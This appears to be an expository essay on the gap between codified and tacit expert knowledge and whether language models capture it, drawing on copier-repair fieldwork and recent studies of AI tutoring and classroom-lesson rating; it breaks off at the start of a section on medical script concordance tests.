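# Textbook accounts and practitioners' tacit knowledge in language models

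## What practitioners know and what gets written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have studied it since the 1950s. Much of their work compares the codified account of a job (the description in textbooks, guidelines and manuals) with practice (what skilled people do when observed). The two often differ. This matters for language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn mostly from text. If the skilled way of doing something was never written down, a model may have learned the textbook version instead, and may offer it to a teacher, doctor or programmer who needed the skilled one.

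In the 1980s, Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), did the best-known study of this gap by following the technicians who repaired the company's large photocopiers. Officially, when a customer called, a technician drove over, read the error code, looked it up and followed the instructions. *Balancing Act* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) retells a case in which this procedure failed. A recently installed copier had never worked properly, and it showed a different error message each time it failed. The technician replaced or adjusted the parts prescribed for each message, but the machine kept failing. He called in a specialist, who could not explain it either. The two men spent the afternoon repeatedly running the copier until it crashed, noting its state each time and telling each other about similar faults they had seen. Late in the day, they worked out the repair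 by combining their observations with these stories. Their colleagues soon learned it too, because the technicians constantly traded such stories, often over breakfast.

One of these stories shows where the manual failed. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* explains that Xerox had redesigned a circuit board so that it no longer burned out when a dicorotron (a part that manages the electrical fields used in copying) short-circuited. With the new board, the machine instead shut down and displayed E053, the code for a blown circuit breaker. The instructions for E053 listed components to replace, but dicorotrons were not among them. If a technician let the machine crash enough times, it would occasionally display a second code, F066, whose instructions led to the faulty part. The technician who told the story had spent four hours with a colleague before they discovered this, and anyone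 who heard it could avoid the same delay.

Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, had already built a general argument on Orr's fieldwork. They called the work as the organisation describes it canonical practice, and the work as people do it non-canonical. In their view the canonical account always falls short, so workers always have to figure out part of the job on the spot. Cox (2005), in *What are communities of practice?*, doubts that the copier technicians can support so broad a claim. Xerox's manual was unusually poor, the technicians still found it useful, and few workers have as much unsupervised time together. The manual's history supports Cox. According to Brand, Xerox had expected to hire less skilled technicians after the Vietnam War, when the supply of people with military training dried up, so it replaced explanations of how the machines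 worked with step-by-step procedures. The technicians still trusted the schematic diagrams, which showed how the parts connected. So at least some of the gap between the manual and the work came from a management decision, and a better manual would have narrowed it.

Practitioners sometimes keep knowledge out of official records because of who might read them. One technician told a PARC researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual, since they might suggest that he was giving non-standard service. He then brought out a private sheet of tips for difficult faults, which showed that he could put this knowledge into words.

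Xerox's researchers eventually got much of the technicians' lore into writing. They had first built an expert system, an older kind of program that reasons from hand-written rules, to help with diagnosis. Technicians who saw it in 1991 thought it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only common faults that everybody could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians submitted and checked themselves. Each tip set out a problem, its cause and a solution. The solution in one tip, on loading coated paper, begins "Contrary to what we have been taught". After two months of an early French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had roughly 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times than 40 similar technicians without it. These results are better evidence for the technicians' methods than anthropologists' praise.

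### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with skills such as cycling and swimming, which people perform well without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how. To explain this, he distinguishes attending to something from relying on it. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments. Attending to the adjustments spoils the ride, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way. We know a face without being able to list the features we recognise it by, and a medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook cannot use the list until they have practised at the bedside. He held that even good instruction leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own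 effort.

Polanyi's slogan was that we know more than we can tell. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that this could mean either that we cannot tell everything at one time or that some of what we know can never be told. The sociologist Harry Collins dealt with this ambiguity by dividing tacit knowledge according to what prevents us from telling it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he names three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, and stresses that most skilled work mixes them.

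Relational knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or hasn't realized that others need to be told. Collins's standard case is an early gas laser, the TEA laser, which laboratories struggled to copy in the 1970s. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) explain that the wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current). Scientists working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, so their lasers could work whether or not anyone knew why. The inductance explanation did not become widely known or appear in print until later.

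Thornton objects that it is odd to call this knowledge if nobody knew the length of the wire mattered; the short wires were a by-product of copying. I think the objection is right about the word. Even so, a record of what skilled people did can contain things that none of them knew and so could not have reported in an interview.

Somatic knowledge is held in the body, as balance is. Polanyi gave a formula for cycling in which a rider tilting by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. The curve should therefore be tighter when the rider tilts more and wider when the rider goes faster. No human rides by working this out, though Collins notes that a robot with fast enough reactions might. A text can thus describe a somatic skill without giving the reader the skill.

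Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working in that community. In Collins's example of baking, a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but someone still has to judge how much a loaf can acceptably vary, and that depends on what the people around them accept. He holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee".

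Relational knowledge is the easiest kind for a system that learns from text, because somebody only has to write it down. Much of the copier lore was relational, or Eureka could not have worked. Somatic knowledge matters less when the job is to produce an answer or a piece of code. The main dispute is over collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists absorb it through talk in small, closed groups, to which language models have no access. That seems true of the talk, but communities also write a great deal in emails, forum threads and comments on one another's work, and they leave traces of their judgement there. Whether a model can learn collective knowledge from those traces has to be tested case by case.

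### What people say about their own work

Like a manual, practitioners' articulated knowledge, meaning what they say when asked how they work, can be a poor guide to what they do. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied professional education, described this gap in *Theory in Practice* (1974). They distinguished a person's espoused theory, which the person gives when asked how they would act, from their theory-in-use, which an observer would infer from their behaviour. In *Action Science* (1985), Argyris and two colleagues described a management consultant who said that when a client disagreed with him, he first established what they disagreed about and then discussed what evidence could settle it. On a tape of an actual disagreement, he pressed his own view and dismissed the client's. He need not have been dishonest, since people can be sincerely wrong about their own methods.

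The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such errors in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and no one mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

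The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about experts, because the shoppers had no special skill and, since the goods were identical, no good reason to report. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one unless it seemed worse. In that case, position affected their choices only through the order of inspection, and they were less wrong to deny its influence than they seem. The experiment still supports the modest point that a fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what produced it. Experts also leave a lot out when they describe their work, even when what they say is accurate.

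### When practice is the worse guide

Expert practice is not always better than the textbook. Experts can depart from the rules out of habit, haste or overconfidence, and from the outside this looks much the same as mastery. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's influential model of skill, novices follow explicit rules, while experts in familiar situations simply see what to do and do it. On this view, an expert who ignores the textbook has outgrown it. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) summarises and defends this account. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that the model badly underrates the analysis and search that experts still carry out.

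In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl tested expert judgement by reviewing about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or parole violation. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues did a similar review of 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

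In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the decisions of individual psychologists who were diagnosing patients from a personality test. He found that each formula was generally more accurate than the psychologist it imitated, probably because it applied the psychologist's own policy more consistently.

The formulas in these studies were based on data, but many textbook rules are not, so the findings don't vindicate manuals in general. Meehl also saw where a formula would fail. If it predicts from years of habit that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people tend to find such exceptions too often.

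*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. It was written jointly by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters. First, the environment must be regular enough that cues a person can notice reliably predict what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognised dangerous infections in infants before blood tests detected them, and researchers later interviewed them to identify the signs they had used, some of which the medical literature had missed. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't meet the first condition, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also agreed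 that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

### How a language model is trained, and what to ask of it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it a very large collection of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up facts, styles and ways of reasoning, because these help with prediction. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. They give it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its attempts from people or other models, and set it tasks that a program can check, such as writing code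 that must pass tests. They then adjust the same numbers to make successful answers more likely. Collins and Thorne's argument that language models rest on the statistics of written text describes pretraining better than post-training, because a model trained on checkable tasks can arrive at methods nobody wrote down.

Whether a model gives the textbook answer where an expert would do something else involves three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The first is whether the model departs from practice. Answering it takes a record of what skilled people do, since their manuals and their own descriptions may both mislead. The second is whether a model that departs from practice lacks the expert's knowledge or has it and fails to use it by default. A model that gives the expert's answer after a small change in the wording of the request has a different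 problem from one that never gives it. The third is whether the model or the expert is right. A panel of experts can establish that a model disagrees with them, but someone has to look at what happened to the patient or pupil to learn whether the experts' advice would have worked better.

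## How expert tutors respond to a child's mistake

When a child gets a sum wrong, a tutor has to guess what the child was thinking and decide how much help to give. Colleges publish tips on this, but good tutors may do something else. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could put good tutors' method into words. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe how expert maths teachers think, once from its training alone and once after reading hundreds of experts' replies to children. They compared both accounts with a third from interviews with experienced teachers. If the model had learned only the textbook version of tutoring, the account based on experts' replies should work better than the one based on training alone.

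### What the teachers said and what they wrote

Both the interviews and the replies come from an earlier study, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used transcripts from a company whose tutors teach by text chat, mostly in schools that serve low-income families. The pupils were in the first to fifth grades, roughly six to eleven years old. Many of the tutors were novices who responded to mistakes with stock phrases. The researchers searched for phrases such as "good try" and "not quite" to find pupils' mistakes. Experienced maths teachers then wrote the reply they would have given instead. This produced 700 excerpts, each with a novice's reply and an expert's.

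In one excerpt, the tutor asked for 15 − 6 and the child answered, "it is 11?" The novice tutor replied, "That was a good effort." The expert tutor told the child that the answer was almost right and showed a way to check it, starting at 15 and counting down six numbers to 9. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model instructed to reply as an experienced teacher would, treated the answer as correct and congratulated the child.

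To find out how experts chose their replies, the researchers used cognitive task analysis, a kind of structured interviewing and observation, with four teachers who each had at least six years' experience. Over several months, two of the teachers rewrote novices' replies to make them more useful and caring, and met regularly with a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two tried out the resulting method, in which a teacher infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, picking from a list of options at each step. For example, a teacher might decide that the child had guessed, that simplifying the question would help, and that the purpose was to help the child understand the topic.

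The teachers who wrote the 700 expert replies made these three choices before writing each one. Their replies are not quite a record of ordinary practice, because the teachers were following the method that came out of the interviews and were not talking to a live child.

Wang and colleagues also asked teachers recruited online to compare replies with the novices' originals, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The experts' replies averaged 1.02, while GPT-4's averaged 0.51 by default. GPT-4's average rose to 0.83 when the researchers gave it the three choices an expert had made for the same excerpt, and to 0.84 when it made those choices itself from the menus. With random choices, it fell to 0.26. Each condition included only 40 excerpts, so small differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that GPT-4 could choose a sensible strategy but usually didn't unless prompted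 to choose one.

In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) had human raters judge replies to 192 dialogues, 60 of them from Wang and colleagues' collection. GPT-4 correctly located the child's mistake in 84% of its replies, against 63% for the human experts. But it gave away the final answer in 47% of its replies, against 9% for the experts, and made the child's next step clear in only 46%, against 76%. Anthropic's Sonnet, by contrast, gave away the answer in only 5% of its replies.

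### Comparing the accounts

Cho and colleagues got the account from training alone by asking GPT-4o to extract the thinking of expert maths teachers as a series of decisions. For the account from behaviour, they also gave it 320 of the excerpts, as many as it could process at once, with the novice and expert replies labelled. For a third version, they used the same excerpts but required exactly three steps, to match the interview account. GPT-4o's training data ended shortly before Wang and colleagues published their paper, so it could not have learned the interview account from that paper.

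The account from training alone reads like a handout for trainee teachers. Its nine steps include considering the pupil's perspective, assessing their grasp of the concept and planning a supportive tone. The account from behaviour has eight steps and is easier to act on. In it, the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the child's effort, explains the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, invites another attempt, checks understanding and finishes with praise.

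In the first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 excerpts it had not seen, with each account separately and with no account. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 10 on each of usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

In the second study, a preregistered experiment, the researchers recruited people online who had never tutored maths and randomly gave each of them either one of the accounts or no guidance. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, and those with an account also saw how two of its steps applied to each example. All of them then wrote replies to five excerpts. GPT-4o graded these replies only for usefulness and caring. The researchers subtracted each novice's score from the expert's score on the same excerpt, so a smaller gap means the novices came closer to the experts.

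| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's score over no guidance | Novices in group | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's training alone | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Experts' behaviour | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |
| Experts' behaviour, in three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |

By this measure, GPT-4o's description of good tutoring, drawn from training alone, helped about as much as the interviews did. In the first study, their scores differed by 0.04 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), so any real difference is probably tiny. GPT-4o's replies also improved when it followed its own description, so it had useful knowledge about tutoring that it was not applying by default. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when Wang and colleagues made it choose a strategy.

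The account drawn from experts' behaviour did better than both of the others. It scored 0.25 points higher than the interview account when GPT-4o wrote the replies and 0.52 points higher when novices did. Forcing it into three steps lowered its score by 0.09 points in the first study and 0.55 in the second. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi held, and that a model can recover some of this unspoken knowledge from what experts do.

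The novices' results are less precise than they look in the table. The gap without guidance was clearly above zero (its confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 1.56), and none of the gaps with guidance was. But the interval for the group with the behaviour account ran from −0.78 to 0.61, and Cho and colleagues warn that this does not show that the novices equalled the experts. In a simpler regression, the interview account did not differ clearly from no guidance, and the type of guidance explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Each group also saw only one version of its account, picked from ten that GPT-4o had written, so some of the differences may be due to the wording of the versions chosen.

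### What earned the higher scores

Most of the behaviour account's lead over the interviews was on caring. In the first study it led by 0.45 points on caring, 0.12 on sounding human and 0.17 on usefulness, though the lead on usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices it led by 0.82 on caring, again with no significant difference in usefulness. Cho and colleagues suggest this was because the account includes an instruction to open by acknowledging the child's effort, which anyone can do. About 60% of the replies written with it began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the account from training alone.

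GPT-4o correctly identified this as a common opening in the experts' replies, but the novices often used it too, which is why searching for "good try" turned up so many mistakes. In the 15 − 6 example, both tutors encouraged the child, but only the expert showed how to count down.

The interview account was also at a disadvantage. It lists "encourage the student" as one of eleven strategies and "motivate the student" as one of eleven intentions, with no advice on when to choose either. Wang and colleagues had made the model choose an option at each step before writing, whereas Cho and colleagues put the lists in the prompt and asked only for a reply. The lists are also a thin summary of months of discussion with teachers. A fuller write-up of the same interviews might have done better, so the comparison can't show that the experts were unable to say more.

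Another test makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the experts' tacit knowledge. Cho and colleagues replaced the behaviour account with general tutoring tips from two American colleges, neither set about maths. GPT-4o's overall scores with either set were statistically indistinguishable from those with the behaviour account, and one set did better on caring. The behaviour account scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, and it beat both sets overall when the researchers repeated the test with all 420 excerpts set aside for testing. The experts' replies therefore probably contributed some useful advice about teaching maths, but in the main analysis a page of published tips raised the overall score about as much as 320 examples of expert work.

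Cho and colleagues also varied the number of excerpts GPT-4o read. The resulting accounts gave erratic scores, near or below the experts', when it read one to three excerpts, and the scores rose and then levelled off when it read more. They take this as evidence that the model was learning how experts decide rather than just copying their style. This evidence is weak, because a model would also need several examples to pick up a style.

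### Whether to trust the grades

The experts' replies scored 0.68 points below those GPT-4o wrote with the behaviour account. Subtracting one reported difference from the other puts the experts only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o with no guidance. The teachers who rated replies for Wang and colleagues saw a large gap between the experts and unaided GPT-4. GPT-4o's being newer may explain part of the change, but the grading probably explains some of it too.

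Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness so that replies lost marks for directly providing the answer. The expert who counted down from 15 to 9 would probably have lost marks under this rule, even though he or she was demonstrating a method the child could use again. Length may also matter. Wang and colleagues limited the models to one sentence because their replies were otherwise up to five or ten times as long as the tutors' messages. Cho and colleagues set no such limit, so GPT-4o could explain and encourage at greater length than the experts had. GPT-4o also graded its own replies in the first study, and model judges can be biased.

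To check GPT-4o's grades, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with maths tutoring experience, four undergraduates and four PhD students, to score 40 of the replies. Their average ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement was stronger on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54), the criterion closest to learning. The 40 replies came from novices, experts and GPT-4o under every kind of guidance, so there were only about six of each kind. The sample is large enough to show that GPT-4o can broadly tell better replies from worse ones, but far too small to confirm that one account beats another by a quarter of a point.

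The check is still more encouraging than some earlier results. Maurya and colleagues found that two smaller model judges agreed poorly with human raters on most aspects of tutoring. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, consider reliable automatic grading an unsolved problem.

Other models reproduced some of the results. When xAI's Grok 4 Fast regraded the replies from both studies, the main findings held. Cho and colleagues also repeated the first study with two Anthropic models from late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of which wrote the accounts, wrote the replies and graded them. The behaviour account again beat the interviews. But there was no significant difference between the three accounts each model wrote, so reading the experts' replies gave no detectable advantage over training alone,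 and the three-step format did no detectable harm. These newer models may have learned more about tutoring from their training. They may also have learned from Wang and colleagues' paper and data, which were public by then. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, the interview account beat all three accounts the model wrote.

These results seem to reflect a style that graders reward, with some useful teaching advice mixed in, more than the recovery of knowledge that experts could not express. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4o's training gave it roughly what the interviews gave, since the same grader applied the same criteria to both and their scores were nearly equal. However, similar scores do not mean that the two accounts contain the same knowledge.

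These grades don't measure which advice helps children learn. The best evidence comes from *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial by some of the researchers behind the interviews. They gave about half of 783 tutors a tool that used the method from the interviews to suggest replies during live lessons. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool, and 62% when their tutor did not. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking, and less often gave generic encouragement (the researchers' example is "That's a good try!"). The trial did not test praise separately, and praise followed by a good explanation may do no harm. But the trial is some evidence that replies based on the interview account improve pupils' results, and Cho and colleagues did not test the behaviour account with children.

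## Judging which lessons help children learn

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had a record of how much children learned, which the tutoring experiment lacked. They asked sixteen language models to rate transcripts of American maths lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with the test results of the teachers' pupils. A model that had learned only the written account of good teaching might favour lessons that sound like that account over those that help children learn.

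The transcripts came from a research project that filmed fourth- and fifth-grade classes (roughly ages nine to eleven). *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (Wang and Demszky, 2023) describes the collection, which covers 317 teachers in four school districts between 2010 and 2013. Hardy and Kim reused that paper's test set of lessons and its prompts for rating them. The models they compared included R1 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation.

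The models rated seven aspects of each lesson. Three came from a general observation instrument: how the teacher managed behaviour, how warm the classroom was, and how well the teacher used discussion to build understanding. The other four came from an instrument for maths teaching: the teacher's explanations, the handling of pupils' mistakes, the pupils' questions and reasoning, and the precision of the mathematical language. The observers had scored the same aspects from video. They were certified beforehand and checked regularly to make sure they applied the scales consistently.

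### Measuring gains and comparing rankings

A value-added measure estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test scores. Researchers predict each pupil's end-of-year score from earlier scores and other information, such as the make-up of the class. They subtract the prediction from the actual score and combine the differences across the teacher's pupils. If a class predicted to average 60 averages 64, the teacher's value added is roughly 4 points. A teacher whose pupils start far behind can therefore still have a high value-added score.

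Hardy and Kim used teachers' value added on two tests, the state's exam and a low-stakes one written for the research project. Both value-added scores cover a teacher's whole year, so neither measures how much students learned from a single lesson. When a model rates one lesson above another, the rating counts as correct if the first lesson's teacher had the higher value added that year.

To add up these comparisons, Hardy and Kim used Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how far two rankings agree. With no ties, it is

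τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Here is an invented example with four lessons.

| Lesson | Model's rating, 1 to 7 | Teacher's value added, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 |
| B | 5 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Four lessons make six pairs. The model ranks A above B and C above D, matching the order of the gains. It reverses the other four pairs because it ranks both A and B above both C and D. So τ is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Only the order matters, so giving everyone high marks does not lower a model's τ.

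Real ratings contain many ties, which change the denominator of τ. Hardy and Kim also divide τ by a correction for noise in the two tests, which moves it further from zero without changing its sign. Ignoring ties and this correction, a τ of −0.2 would mean that a model put 60 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 for random guessing.

### What the ratings tracked

The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the observers' ratings. Even when two models rated different aspects, their ratings were more closely related than the models' and observers' ratings of the same aspect. This suggests that the models' ratings mostly reflected one general impression of good teaching, whichever aspect the models were prompted to rate.

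Language models can share a mistake because developers train them on much the same internet text. Agreement between them is therefore less reassuring than agreement between people who work independently, who are usually unlikely to make the same mistake. Hardy and Kim were at first encouraged by how consistent the ratings were, and found the problem only when they looked at children's learning.

In their main analysis, which covered four of the seven aspects, the models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with pupils' gains, and often agreed less. A second analysis adjusted for differences between districts, schools, classes and lessons. An appendix extends this second analysis to all seven aspects, and the average τ was negative for each.

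| Aspect | Models' average τ with pupils' gains | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Managing behaviour | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
| Handling pupils' mistakes | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precise language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Warmth of the classroom | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Discussion | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

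These figures probably depend on the adjustments, some of which are debatable. One removes the effect of teachers' mathematical knowledge, and another removes the effect of their knowledge of common misconceptions. Teachers who know these things may well explain better, so the adjustments could remove part of what a good rating should measure. But the simpler analysis gave results in the same direction, with a typical τ of about −0.15 for handling mistakes.

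A few smaller or older models were slightly better at judging which lessons helped children learn, but agreed less with the observers. Hardy and Kim read the output of these models and found that they were often not applying the instrument at all. The models seemed to be responding to superficial features of the transcript that happened to coincide with higher learning gains in this sample.

Extra reasoning did not help. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before it answers, was not measurably better than DeepSeek-V3.1 at matching either the observers' judgments or the learning gains. Prompts that asked models to reason step by step gave similar results.

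Hardy and Kim also tried combining models, which normally improves accuracy because errors in different directions cancel. When they gave more weight to models that scored well on a test of knowledge about teaching, the typical τ for handling mistakes moved from about −0.15 to −0.28. When they kept only the cases where three models gave identical ratings, τ for managing behaviour fell below −0.2. Both results make sense if the models share a bias. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each model but keeps what their ratings have in common, so if that common part is negatively correlated with pupils' gains, the average will be more negatively correlated with them.

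### Where the error came from

A developer who saw these results might try a different model or rewrite the prompt. To estimate how much either change could help, Hardy and Kim put the ratings and the gains on a common scale and squared the difference between them. They then calculated how much of the variation in this error was associated with the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching, the piece of transcript, and each combination of these.

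Hardy and Kim estimated that the choice of model accounted for about 5% to 7% of the variation, depending on the estimate, the choice of prompt for 1% or 2%, and particular pairings of model and prompt for another 1% or 2%. They write in the published abstract that choosing the model, the prompt or both "only reliably accounts for 15%" of the error. They conclude that looking for a better model or prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

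That conclusion is better supported for models than for prompts. Hardy and Kim tried sixteen models but only three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one based on systems that look up reference material. With so few kinds of prompt, the estimate for prompts is very uncertain, with an interval of 0% to 46%.

They also argue that roughly half of the variation is shared across models, because terms involving the model or the prompt add up to only about half. This may overstate the shared portion, since the other half includes about 24% that fits no pattern in the analysis, some of which may be noise. By their own calculation, only about 15% of the models' error varied with the aspect being rated, alone or in combination with the piece of transcript, compared with 59% for the human observers. The observers' errors were concentrated in particular parts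 of the instrument, as one would expect if some parts have little to do with test scores. Much of the models' error depended on which model was reading which transcript with which prompt. The correlations between models and the failure of the combinations are better evidence of a shared bias than this breakdown.

### Whether models know only the language of teaching

Hardy and Kim think models have learned how people write about good teaching, and can use its vocabulary fluently, but have not learned to recognise what helps pupils. They blame the training data. American privacy laws protect children's school records, so transcripts of real lessons are almost absent from the internet. Researchers released an anonymised set only in 2023, in a form that the programs collecting training text cannot easily reach. The observers' scores and the pupils' results are stored separately from the transcripts.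 Teaching materials are easy to find online, but reviews have judged most of the popular ones to be poor.

This explanation is plausible, but Hardy and Kim did not test it directly. They did not compare models with different training data or check whether the lessons the models preferred were the ones a teaching handbook would recommend. Post-training could also have given the models similar preferences.

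Value-added measures are noisy. Hardy and Kim say they are about as accurate as predicting a professional baseball pitcher's results from the previous year's. Linking them to a few minutes of one lesson is harder still. Even the trained observers' ratings correlated only weakly with the gains, with τ between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four main aspects. For handling mistakes, τ was 0.02, and the correlation passed only five of seven checks of whether it was real. Earlier research that averaged many ratings per teacher found correlations of only 0.09 for the maths instrument and 0.18 for the general one.

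Random noise can explain why a correlation is weak, but it pulls correlations towards zero and would not make them negative for aspect after aspect. A peculiarity of the sample could produce that pattern. All sixteen models read the same lessons by the same few hundred teachers, so their results are not sixteen independent findings. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the test set may contain confounding factors they did not observe, although their adjustments made the negative results stronger.

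The models also had less information than the observers, because they read part of a transcript while the observers watched video. This probably matters most for judging how well teachers manage behaviour, where the models did worst. In a calm class the teacher may say almost nothing about behaviour, while a transcript of an unruly class is full of instructions and warnings. A model could mistake these for skilful management, though nobody has checked whether this happened.

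Transcripts contain some relevant information. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) reports correlations of up to 0.48 between automated scores based on text and observers' scores based on video, which is close to the agreement between human observers. This shows only that text can predict observers' opinions. Liu and Cohen (2021), in *Measuring Teaching Practices at Scale*, analysed nearly 1,000 transcripts of English lessons and found that their text-based measure of teacher-centred instruction consistently predicted lower value added.

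Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, trained small language models on observers' ratings from the same collection of maths lessons. As the models agreed more closely with the observers, their combined scores generally matched pupils' gains better too. However, the method weights the scores to produce the best match with gains, so it could hardly have shown a negative relationship. For single aspects of teaching, closer agreement with observers sometimes went with a worse match with gains. The transcripts therefore contain some information about learning, but it is uncertain how much of it a better reader could recover for any one aspect.

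The observers applied written definitions that they had trained to use, so their ratings reflect a careful reading of a codified account of good teaching rather than expert practice. A model that disagrees with them departs from that account, but an excellent teacher might too, which weakens the study as evidence that models miss what skilled teachers know. The study is better evidence about the quality of the models' judgement, because it includes an outcome measure and the models did badly on it.

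Even that measure covers only part of what schools are for. Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce* points out that teachers can instil good habits or make pupils feel safe and welcome without this showing in test scores. The models' preference for certain lessons might be sensible by one of those standards, but it would still mislead a school that used the ratings to find the teachers whose pupils learn the most maths.

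It is also unclear whether the models lack the knowledge or failed to use it. The reasoning models and the step-by-step prompts did no better, which is some evidence that the models lack it. But the prompts included no examples of lessons with their results, and Hardy and Kim say their findings do not prove that language models could never do the task.

The newest models that Hardy and Kim name date from 2025, and later work has not repeated their comparison with pupils' learning gains. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) tested GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1 on labelling what pupils said in class, and found that GPT-5.1 came closest to labels from current and former teachers. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) used the same collection of maths lessons to score the quality of teachers' feedback, but treated a single expert's rating of each lesson as correct. Neither paper checked its scores against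 pupils' gains, so it remains unknown whether newer models are better at judging which lessons help children learn.

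## Revising a diagnosis when new information arrives

The script concordance test, used in medical schools, marks people by how closely their judgements match those of experienced doctors. It has no written standard like the definitions of good teaching that observers used to rate maths lessons for Hardy and Kim. It focuses on deciding how much a new fact matters to a suspected diagnosis, which is hard to learn from a textbook. In a study reported in 2025, ten language models scored below experienced doctors on the test and often changed their estimates sharply where the doctors left theirs unchanged. But models did better than doctors in two studies from 2026, one of which also raises doubts about expert panels.

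### How the test works

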